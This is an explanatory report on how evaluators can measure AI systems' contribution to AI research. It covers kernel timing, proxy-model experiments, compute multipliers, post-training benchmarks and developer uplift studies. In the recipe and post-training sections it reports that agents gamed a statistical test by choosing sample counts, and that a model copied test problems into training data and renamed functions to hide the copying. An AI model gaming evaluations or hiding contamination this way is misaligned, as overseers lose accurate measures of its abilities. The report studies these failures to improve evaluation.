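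A test can keep input sizes fixed, because tailoring a kernel to known sizes is legitimate, but they have to be the sizes the next training run will use. Suppose a new kernel takes half as long as the old one on sizes that account for 20% of the old kernel's running time, and 10% longer on the rest. Total running time falls by only 2%, although a test on the favourable sizes alone would show the new kernel running twice as fast. The evaluator can avoid this error by logging how often each size occurs in a real training run and weighting the timings to match. Results can also vary between chips. In the original KernelBench study, one model's kernels beat PyTorch on 36% of middle-level tasks on one type of Nvidia chip and 47% on another.

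A kernel can pass all these checks and still harm training. KernelBench originally accepted errors of up to 0.01, and *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the limit to 0.0001. Small errors may still build up over millions of steps, so a laboratory should train a proxy model with each version of the kernel and compare the results. It should also check memory use, because 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory use, which could force the laboratory to process less data at a time and lose the speedup.

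### Tools that save failed runs

Debugging agents, monitoring tools and data pipelines also save chip time. The evaluator has no single operation to time with and without them, so has to measure their effect on the laboratory's work as a whole.

A useful measure of debugging and monitoring is how many chip-hours of failed runs they prevent. Suppose crashes and faulty runs waste 8% of a laboratory's chip time, and an agent that spots trouble early reduces this to 5%. The useful share rises from 92% to 95%, which is about 3.3% more useful chip time and a larger gain than the kernel gave in the worked example. More reliable chips could produce the same improvement, so the laboratory should let the agent watch a random half of its runs and compare them with the other half. It also has to subtract the time lost when the agent mistakenly stops a healthy run.

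Experiments completed per unit of compute is a broader measure. If a team used to finish 200 experiments with a million chip-hours and now finishes 230 of the same kind, it gets 15% more out of its experiment compute. The comparison fails if the new experiments are smaller or less informative, which is a real risk because AI makes it easy to launch experiments that nobody needs. It is safer to count only experiments of a standard size whose results the team used to make a decision.

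The same measure works for a data pipeline that keeps chips from waiting for data. A pipeline that selects better data makes the model learn more from each step, so the evaluator has to train proxy models to find how much extra compute would have lowered the loss by the same amount.

Some tools mainly save people's time. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. In two days, it also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task on which people had previously spent months. Such savings count towards labour uplift, and the evaluator shouldn't add them to the compute multiplier unless the researchers' extra time leads to further improvements.

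### Chip design

A better chip takes the longest to benefit a successor model. Engineers must finish the design and send it to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory must then make the chips, and a laboratory must install them in large numbers before it can train a model on them.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices. Google checked that the simpler circuit still worked correctly, then built it into an upcoming TPU, its own AI chip. A year later, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips.

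OpenAI's Jalapeño took about nine months from the first circuit code to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome (2026). OpenAI credits its models with speeding up the work, but no second team designed the same chip without AI, so we can't tell from the nine months how much time AI saved. Jalapeño's effect on successor models will be indirect, because OpenAI didn't design it for training, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out. It can free other chips for training by serving users.

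On 18 November 2026 OpenAI reported that it was using the same approach with the chipmaker AMD. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, adds that the work reportedly fitted a year of development into less than five months. PPA stands for power, performance and area, the three quantities that chip designers trade against one another. AMD could use some of the 14% gain to save power or make the chip smaller, so the chip won't necessarily train models 14% faster. To estimate the value for training, an evaluator would have to simulate the same training workload on the old and new designs, with the same limit on power.

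Suppose an AI system improves a circuit three months before tape-out, the chips reach data centres a year after tape-out, and a laboratory needs six more months to train and test a model on them. The contribution lag is then 21 months, long enough for many other changes to obscure the chip's effect. When the designers adopt the circuit, the evaluator should therefore record its simulated gain and which AI system proposed it.

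## Testing training data, recipes and research ideas by training small models

A faster kernel shortens a training run without changing what the model learns, whereas better data or a better recipe helps the model learn more from a run of the same length. Timing the run can't measure that gain, so the evaluator has to train proxy models with and without the AI's contribution.

### The paired experiment

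The evaluator copies the laboratory's current recipe and changes only what the AI contributed. The contribution might be a new data filter or a change to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each training step. The evaluator then trains a proxy model with each version, using the same amount of compute. Using the same number of steps instead would make a change that slows each step look better than it is.

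Both versions also need equal tuning. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, can affect the result more than the change being tested. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers long considered SGD, an old optimiser, inherently worse than the newer Adam for training transformers. A later study found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. An agent that tunes only its own version can likewise make it look better than it is.

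A single pair of runs is weak evidence, because the result depends partly on the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The evaluator therefore trains each version with several seeds and compares the averages. Using the same seeds for both versions can remove much of the noise. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a 2026 test in which AI agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, agents in 42 of about 100 runs discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss much less than switching seeds does. Several then compared recipes on shared seeds, which let them detect smaller gains without using more compute. Sharing seeds helps less when testing a new data set, because the two models read different text even with the same seed.

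Finally, the evaluator scores both models on text or tasks that neither model trained on and that the AI has never seen. The evaluator should fix the measure and the number of seeds in advance. In earlier runs at Prime Intellect, agents could choose the number of samples, and some exploited this to pass the statistical test. The company then required eight runs on fixed seeds with an average loss below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the real target of 3.28. A recipe that only just met the real target would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries.

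### From a difference in loss to a compute multiplier

A difference in loss means little to anyone deciding how much an AI system contributed. To convert it into a compute multiplier, the evaluator needs to know how loss falls as compute grows. For a fixed recipe it roughly follows a scaling law,

L = E + A × C⁻ᵃ

where *C* is training compute and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. *A* and *a* are constants that the evaluator fits to past runs, and *a* sets how quickly loss falls.

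If the new recipe has a multiplier of *m*, then with compute *C* it does as well as the old recipe would with compute *mC*. The two losses are therefore

L_old − E = A × C⁻ᵃ

L_new − E = A × (mC)⁻ᵃ

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels *A* and *C* and leaves *m* to the power *a* on the right. Solving for *m* gives

m = ((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/a)

If *E* = 1.70, *a* = 0.15 and the loss falls from 2.50 to 2.48, the ratio is 0.80/0.78, or 1.0256. Raising it to the power 1/0.15 gives about 1.18, so a drop in loss of less than 1% is equivalent to about 18% more compute.

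The same arithmetic magnifies noise in the loss. Suppose the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. With one run per recipe, the difference of 0.02 has a margin of error (two standard errors) of about 0.028, so *m* could be anywhere from 0.93 to 1.51, and the change might be harmful. With eight runs per recipe, the margin shrinks to 0.01 and *m* lies between about 1.09 and 1.29. Halving that margin would take 32 runs per recipe.

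Running more seeds doesn't correct errors in the constants. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 and cite published values from 0.092 to 0.154. With *a* at 0.093, the losses in the example give a multiplier of 1.31 instead of 1.18. Keeping *a* at 0.15 but raising *E* to 1.9, the value they use, gives 1.25. The evaluator should either fit all three constants to the laboratory's own runs or avoid the formula by training the old recipe with more and more compute until it matches the new one. The second method takes more runs but doesn't require assuming an exponent.

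When an AI system has contributed several changes, the evaluator also needs to compare a model that has all of them with one that has none. Gundlach and colleagues measured a series of historical improvements one by one, and the product of the individual multipliers was 21.7. The multiplier for all the improvements together was only 7.9.

### Training data

Loss is a poor way to compare data sets, because a model trained on encyclopaedia articles will predict encyclopaedia articles well whatever else it can do. Scores on a varied set of tasks are fairer. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the nearest public example of the paired experiment for data, uses ten fairly easy benchmarks. It combined open training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 at different compute budgets. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025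 text gave a multiplier of 12.0, and switching recipes gave 3.7. Changing both together gave a multiplier of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate figures.

Small models fail hard benchmark questions whatever data they train on, which makes it difficult to compare datasets by the models' scores. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that, on two coding benchmarks, the number of correct answers from small models was almost useless for predicting which data would be better for a larger model. Measuring the probability that the small models gave to the correct answer identified the better data about 80% of the time.

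A data filter can help a proxy model more than it helps the full run. Suppose a laboratory has 10 trillion tokens of text and an AI system writes a filter that keeps the best tenth. A proxy model can train on 20 billion of those tokens without repeating any, but a full run of 15 trillion tokens would repeat each one 15 times, and models learn less from repeated text. The evaluator can reproduce the repetition by cutting the collection to 1/750 of its size before applying the filter. Small models may also gain more from clean data than large ones, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text, according to Dwarkesh Podcast.

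The evaluator should compare synthetic data, meaning text or problems that a model has written, with the best other use of the same source material. One version of the proxy model trains on the original text, repeated as often as necessary, and the other trains on a mixture of the original and the AI's additions. Dwarkesh Podcast lists this comparison among the questions it left open. The evaluator should separately report the compute used to write the data, which can exceed the compute used to train the proxy model. If several later models use the data set, that compute is spread across them.

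Even a large gain from synthetic data in a small model may not carry over to the next frontier model. A small model that trains on a strong model's answers picks up some of the strong model's abilities (distillation), but the laboratory already has those abilities in the strong model. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that distillation explains most of the gains in inference efficiency, which make a given level of ability cheaper to run. Those gains are useful to customers but don't make frontier models more capable.

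To separate distillation from new information, the evaluator can train another proxy on an equal amount of the strong model's ordinary answers. If the proxy scores 40% without synthetic data, 52% with ordinary answers and 55% with the data set the AI designed, the design accounts for three points of the gain and distillation for the other twelve. The evaluator can also repeat the test with larger proxies, because a gain that shrinks as the proxy approaches the strong model's level probably came from distillation. Information that is new to the strong model has to come from outside it, for example from a program that checks answers. If the model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and the program picks out the correct one, the resulting data contain something the model couldn't produce reliably.

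Reinforcement learning uses training environments, which are tasks with an automatic check on the result. To test environments made by an AI, the evaluator trains two copies of a small model with the same amount of compute, one on the current environments and the other with some of them replaced by the AI's. Both copies are then tested on tasks from another source. The value of the new environments is the extra compute the old ones would need to reach the same score. The small model must be able to solve some of the tasks, because it learns nothing from those it always fails. Someone should also read a sample of the checking programs, since the model learns to exploit any faults in them.

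### Recipes

Most public tests of AI-made recipes use the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. In April, METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four were credited to an AI agent alongside a person. In one of them, the agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. All four were real improvements, but METR rated none as a deep idea. Recent human records were similar, so we can't conclude from four cases that AI's ideas are shallower.

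Public records are weak evidence of how much AI contributes because they omit failed attempts. METR (2026) added in July that the recorded successes are hard to weigh against human effort. Controlled tests avoid part of this problem by giving every agent the same starting point and counting all its runs.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the records into tasks. The agent starts from the code of one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the human improvement that it recovers:

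score = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next human record)

If people cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches nine, it scores 0.5. The best agent averaged about 0.46 when given descriptions of the human solution, including pseudocode. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 0.2. In a harder version, the agent had to keep building on its own code, and by the third record it matched none of the time people had saved.

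A year later, agents did far better with less help. Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models, without internet access or hints, on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closes 82% of the gap, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 8%. If every step uses the same compute, Fable 5's recipe has a compute multiplier of 1.21 at this size, compared with 1.27 for the human record.

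These results somewhat overstate the models' ability. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and extended only the promising ones, and Fable 5 needed almost nine days. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. The better models had much the same ideas as the weaker ones but ran better experiments. They retested borderline results on more seeds, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed.

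Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a simpler method called autoresearch in early 2026. According to Fortune (2026), an AI agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. The newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that each experiment took about five minutes, and that the agent kept a change only if the loss improved. With one short run per change, the agent can keep useless changes and discard good ones because of noise, so the results needed a separate check. Karpathy applied all 20 changes together to a larger model, and its training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a multiplier of 1.12, or about 0.6% per change. The larger model was still small, but this is a measured gain on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

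*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training. It gave agents a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and ten hours on one chip to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. The test covered 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models before post-training and 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained.

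Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to format their answers. Showing the base models a few example answers, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. The agents' clearest successes were narrow. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but Google's version also had to handle other tasks. To judge whether an AI-made recipe would help a successor, an evaluator should therefore also test the abilities the agent was not trying to improve.

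Newer agents come much closer to the developers' results. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% with one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the official version. It scored higher than the official version on function calling (93.5% against 84%) and much lower on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%). Laboratories may soon train models for this kind of task, and high scores would then be weaker evidence of ability in other research. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) already generates practice tasks for that purpose.

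PostTrainBench also shows why the final test has to stay hidden. The rules prohibited training on test questions, yet an audit flagged 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. It also used a public data set that contained problems derived from the test, which an honest researcher could do by accident. The evaluator should keep the test on a machine the agent can't reach and search the training data for close matches to test questions.

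### Research ideas

A research idea doesn't help a successor model until someone carries it out, but choosing well among ideas saves compute on experiments right away. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI can choose by asking it which of two ideas from a conference paper did better on benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 older pairs and could look up earlier papers was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while standard models did no better than guessing.

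The comparison with people is much smaller. On 45 pairs about language models, the AI was right on 64.4% of them and the majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, far less than a laboratory would before committing a lot of compute. With so few pairs, the AI's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which no model could have memorised, the AI was right on 21, a result that guessing could also produce. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since trained much smaller models for the same task.

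The unpublished ideas came from a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto in which both AI and human experts proposed research projects. Reviewers who read only the proposals rated the AI's ideas as more novel. Other researchers then carried out some of the ideas, and the reviewers' scores fell further for the AI's ideas than for the experts', so the AI's ideas no longer scored higher. Ratings of untested ideas are therefore weak evidence of a contribution. Testing ideas properly takes a lot of work, though. The ideas that Wen and colleagues used took an average of 103 hours each to carry out.

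To compare an AI's research ideas fairly with those of a group of researchers, the evaluator gives both the same background information and deadline, and asks each for a ranked list. Someone who takes no further part rewrites all the ideas in one format, removes the names and ranks, and shuffles them. The people or agents who carry out the ideas then spend the same time and compute on each. The tests have to include at least a random sample of the low-ranked ideas, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the ranking was any good. The evaluator should also check whether ideas failed because of bugs in the code. In Prime Intellect's test, Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful change because of its own programming errors.

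The score has to include the compute used to test bad ideas. Suppose each test uses 0.1% of the compute for the next main training run and each good idea has a multiplier of 1.02. The researchers propose ten ideas, of which three are good, so the laboratory gets a combined multiplier of 1.06 by using 1% of the run's compute on tests. The AI proposes 100 ideas, of which five are good, but does not rank them usefully. Testing them all uses 10% and yields a multiplier of 1.10, so the laboratory saves about as much compute on the next run as it used on tests, and has a net gain only if the improvements carry over to later runs. If the AI had ranked four of its good ideas in the top 20, the laboratory could have tested only those 20 and got a multiplier of 1.08 using 2% of the run's compute.

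A success rate below 3% was acceptable for Autoresearch because its experiments took minutes. At the same rate, if each test used a thousand chip-hours, failed tests would use about 34,000 chip-hours for every success. An AI system that is useful for small experiments may therefore waste compute on large ones.

### Whether small gains survive at full scale

Everything so far assumes that a change that helps a small model will also help a large one, which is sometimes true. For example, a contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun invented the Muon optimiser on a 124-million-parameter model, and according to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it at frontier scale.

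Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small models correctly predict which of two text collections will train a better large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three seeds each. For about 80% of pairs of collections, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. Extrapolating a curve through several smaller sizes was no more accurate for the same compute. Some of the errors were noise, since the seed alone could shift a large model's accuracy by two percentage points. In other cases, the ranking of the collections may actually have changed as the models grew.

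An error rate of one in five is tolerable for screening, but the largest models in this test used only about 45 times as much compute as those with 150 million parameters. A frontier run uses more than ten thousand times as much compute as those largest models, so a laboratory that relies on small proxy models has to extrapolate much further.

Gundlach and colleagues explain part of the problem by treating the multiplier as a function of compute instead of a fixed number. For most of the changes they tested, including the switch from SGD to Adam, the multiplier stayed about the same as models grew, but for the switch from LSTMs to transformers it kept growing. They estimate a 352-fold gain from LSTMs to early transformers at 2023 compute budgets, a long extrapolation from their own models, which had at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also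 considers it possible that a handful of such changes account for much of the industry's measured gain in efficiency.

Proxy tests can be wrong in two ways: a gain may fade as models grow, or an idea that looks useless on a small model may turn out to be valuable on a large one. The second error is easy to miss because researchers usually drop an idea after a poor first result. An evaluator who tests only on small models could therefore overlook an AI system's most important contribution.

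The remedy is to repeat the paired experiment at three or more sizes and look at the trend in *m*. The nanochat project, on which Karpathy ran autoresearch, already has a similar rule that a record is accepted only if the change is likely to work across model sizes. The table gives invented results for three changes, each tested at three compute budgets.

| Change | *m* at 10¹⁸ operations | *m* at 10¹⁹ | *m* at 10²⁰ | Likely value at 10²² |
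|---|---|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.19 | About 1.18 |
| New data filter | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.07 | None |
| New architecture | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.10 | About 1.19 |

At the smallest size, the filter looks as good as the optimiser and the architecture looks almost worthless. The estimates in the last column assume that the logarithm of *m* changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. This assumption becomes less safe the further one extrapolates.

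The trend is visible only if the noise is smaller than the change in *m*. In the earlier example, eight seeds per recipe left a range from 1.09 to 1.29, too wide to tell the filter from the optimiser. Shared seeds reduce the noise, and the evaluator can use more of the available compute to repeat the small runs, since each needs little. At the largest size, a laboratory may have enough compute for only one or two pairs of runs. It should then report a range for *m* at full scale and exclude changes whose range includes 1 from any total.

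Some contributions may not pay off until more chips are available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's capabilities only if there is enough training compute to use them. If an AI system designed an architecture with this limitation, its immediate successor might gain little from it, while a model two generations later might gain a lot. The contribution lag would then include the time needed to build the data centres. Laboratories should therefore keep the code and results of ideas whose multiplier was rising, and test them again when they have more compute.

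## Uplift studies: how much faster researchers work with AI

Evaluators can time a kernel or train a proxy model when AI has produced something they can test separately, but much of AI's help produces no such output. For example, a researcher who asks a model to explain old code or fix a bug may reach a good idea a week sooner, and the records will contain only the researcher's idea. Uplift studies are meant to measure this help by comparing how people work with and without AI.

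### The randomised design

People use AI where they expect it to help, so comparing the tasks they did with AI to the ones they did without it would confuse the effect of the tool with the choice of task. A randomised trial avoids this by deciding at random which tasks allow AI. Participants first list the tasks they plan to do and forecast how long each would take, and then a coin flip for each task determines whether they may use AI. Because the list is fixed before the coin flip, nobody can make AI look better by splitting one job into three.

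The usual outcome is time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

If S is −50%, tasks take half as long with AI. Labour uplift on those tasks is 1/(1 + S), which in this case is 2.

Chance may put harder tasks in one group, and the forecasts help to correct for that. In its simplest form, the evaluator fits

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time) + noise

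where AI is 1 if the participant could use it and 0 otherwise. The estimate of S is then eᵇ − 1. The evaluator can also fix the time and compare quality, with reviewers who don't know which work involved AI. A study that measures only time should at least check that people didn't hand in worse work when they had AI.

### METR's trial of 2025

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

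Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), a labour uplift of about 0.84. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many tasks and roughly $300,000 in pay.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they weren't bad at judging time in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times.

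Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and used that time for prompting, waiting and checking instead. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, so people working on new projects or unfamiliar code could have gained time even with the tools available then. The tools have changed so much that the 19% figure is now out of date. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured effect matters more today, because most newer evidence on uplift comes from asking people.

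### Why the trial became hard to repeat

In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures correspond to labour uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect.

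When METR (2026) published these results in February, it said they were unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the trial's rules.

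A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on the first eight and 90% on the last two. Across all ten tasks, it cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves the last two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

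The trial had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

One possible fix is a short, intense and better-paid trial. Another is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then can't withhold individual tasks, but recruiting becomes even harder, and the estimate is less precise because people differ so much in speed.

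### Faster tasks and more valuable work

Even a perfect measurement of time on tasks would not show how much more useful work people get done, because AI changes what they choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four code changes. AI halves the time each code change takes but does not speed up writing documents. The engineer still splits the day equally and now makes eight code changes.

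The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. In general, if the engineer did *xⱼ* units of task *j* before AI and *x′ⱼ* units afterwards, and each unit takes *tⱼ* hours without AI and *t′ⱼ* hours with it,

uplift on old tasks = Σ *tⱼxⱼ* / Σ *t′ⱼxⱼ*

uplift on new tasks = Σ *tⱼx′ⱼ* / Σ *t′ⱼx′ⱼ*

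If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. Uplift on old tasks understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has sped up. Uplift on new tasks is too high because it treats work that nobody would have done without AI as if it were worth all the hours it would have taken. If the engineer's value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by a factor of 1.41. The range widens as AI gets better. When the time for a code change falls from five hours to one, the uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks.

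METR calls a task that people do only because AI has reduced the effort involved a "Cadillac task". Such tasks are common. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This work included dashboards, small tools, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. An exploratory experiment can matter a great deal to a successor model, so an evaluator shouldn't value all of this work at zero.

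Time spent on work other than coding also limits the gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before and nothing else has sped up, a standard economic model (Cobb–Douglas) gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. AI also tends to write longer code for the same purpose. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long, a rough central figure from METR's 2025 trial, the uplift falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

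### Asking staff

Surveys are the easiest substitute for a trial. Chan and colleagues list them among the most straightforward metrics for a company to start with, whereas trials comparing people and AI take much more effort.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. To measure value, it asked how long they would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. A laboratory that asks only "how much faster are you?" may therefore get a number up to about twice as high as the increase in value.

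The value figures may also be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR advises laboratories to ask managers or productivity researchers these questions, since they may judge a team's output more soberly than the team does.

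Anthropic's staff have reported increasing productivity gains in its surveys. In August 2025 the average reported gain was 50%. In February 2026, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document that reports a model's test results), 16 technical staff estimated gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, or twice as productive. Kwa puts the median for March 2026 at four times the output. METR says the survey figures for Claude Mythos Preview came from a poll of 130 people on Slack.

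The rise is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The surveys reached different people, and Anthropic attributes the fairly modest February figures to a sample that was no longer limited to heavy users. Someone who reports four times the output may also be including dashboards in that total. Subtracting 40 percentage points, the error from the 2025 trial, would not reliably correct the figures, because that error came from different people using much weaker tools.

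### Sixteen answers and a safety decision

Anthropic also asked the 16 staff whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its tools and harness, would have a better than even chance of being a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. A yes would have supported stricter safeguards. Anthropic reported a unanimous no, and its safety case rested mainly on this result.

The first round of answers was less clear. Eleven people said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers inconsistent with this view, such as very low estimates of their own uplift. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

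METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. One significant objection is that the lowest answer option, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1%, but only the second group's estimates would support a claim that the risk is very low.

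METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately. Its 2025 trial had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on work they have just done, and this question was harder because staff had to predict what a model might do after improvements that nobody had made yet. Some respondents may also have spent little time with the model.

METR treated three further points as minor. First, the survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input to ruling the safety threshold in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Second, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and they might have felt pressure to back down in a direct conversation. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Third, the sample of 16 people was small. If 17% of all technical staff had believed in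 replacement, a random sample of that size would have contained none of them about one time in twenty.

Anthropic also wrongly counted one of the five people as a no, when that person never gave a direct answer after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

Better answers would not have addressed METR's objection that progress could speed up greatly before full automation. For example, AI could take over all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still set the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without argument, that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, such as biology.

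METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

Anthropic's known reply addressed only one objection. It told METR that the person without a direct answer "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary, and dropped that objection and a minor one from the second version of its review. It kept its objections to the answer scale, the staff's calibration and the focus on full automation. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and METR removed nothing from the review at Anthropic's request.

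For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, a description of how long each person had used the model, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. The survey for the next model took place in April, too early to use these recommendations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's system card, one of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

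### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of every session, so an evaluator can study real work without forbidding AI use. Deng (2026), in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, used 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff in January 2026. To estimate the time people had spent, Deng counted the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message to the agent. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript, ignored failed and abandoned work, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the rest. Dividing the engineer's estimated time by the time people had spent gave a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

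Deng treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, but most were too high. The window count also leaves out time spent reading the agent's work without typing. Cadillac tasks inflate the result further. For one person, work that wouldn't have happened without AI made up 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight code changes. Transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. If someone works four times as fast during four hours with the agent and spends another four hours in meetings, the speedup for the whole day is (16 + 4)/8, or 2.5.

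Deng asked several of the staff for their own estimates, and every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts. People overestimated AI's help in 2025, so a method that gives even higher estimates is a poor guide to the level of uplift. It may be better for comparing one person or month with another. The person with the largest time savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A trial that gives people one task at a time would miss any gain from running several agents at once.

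Epoch AI used similar model-based estimates for the engineers behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also treats the estimates as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### People, AI and mixed teams on one task

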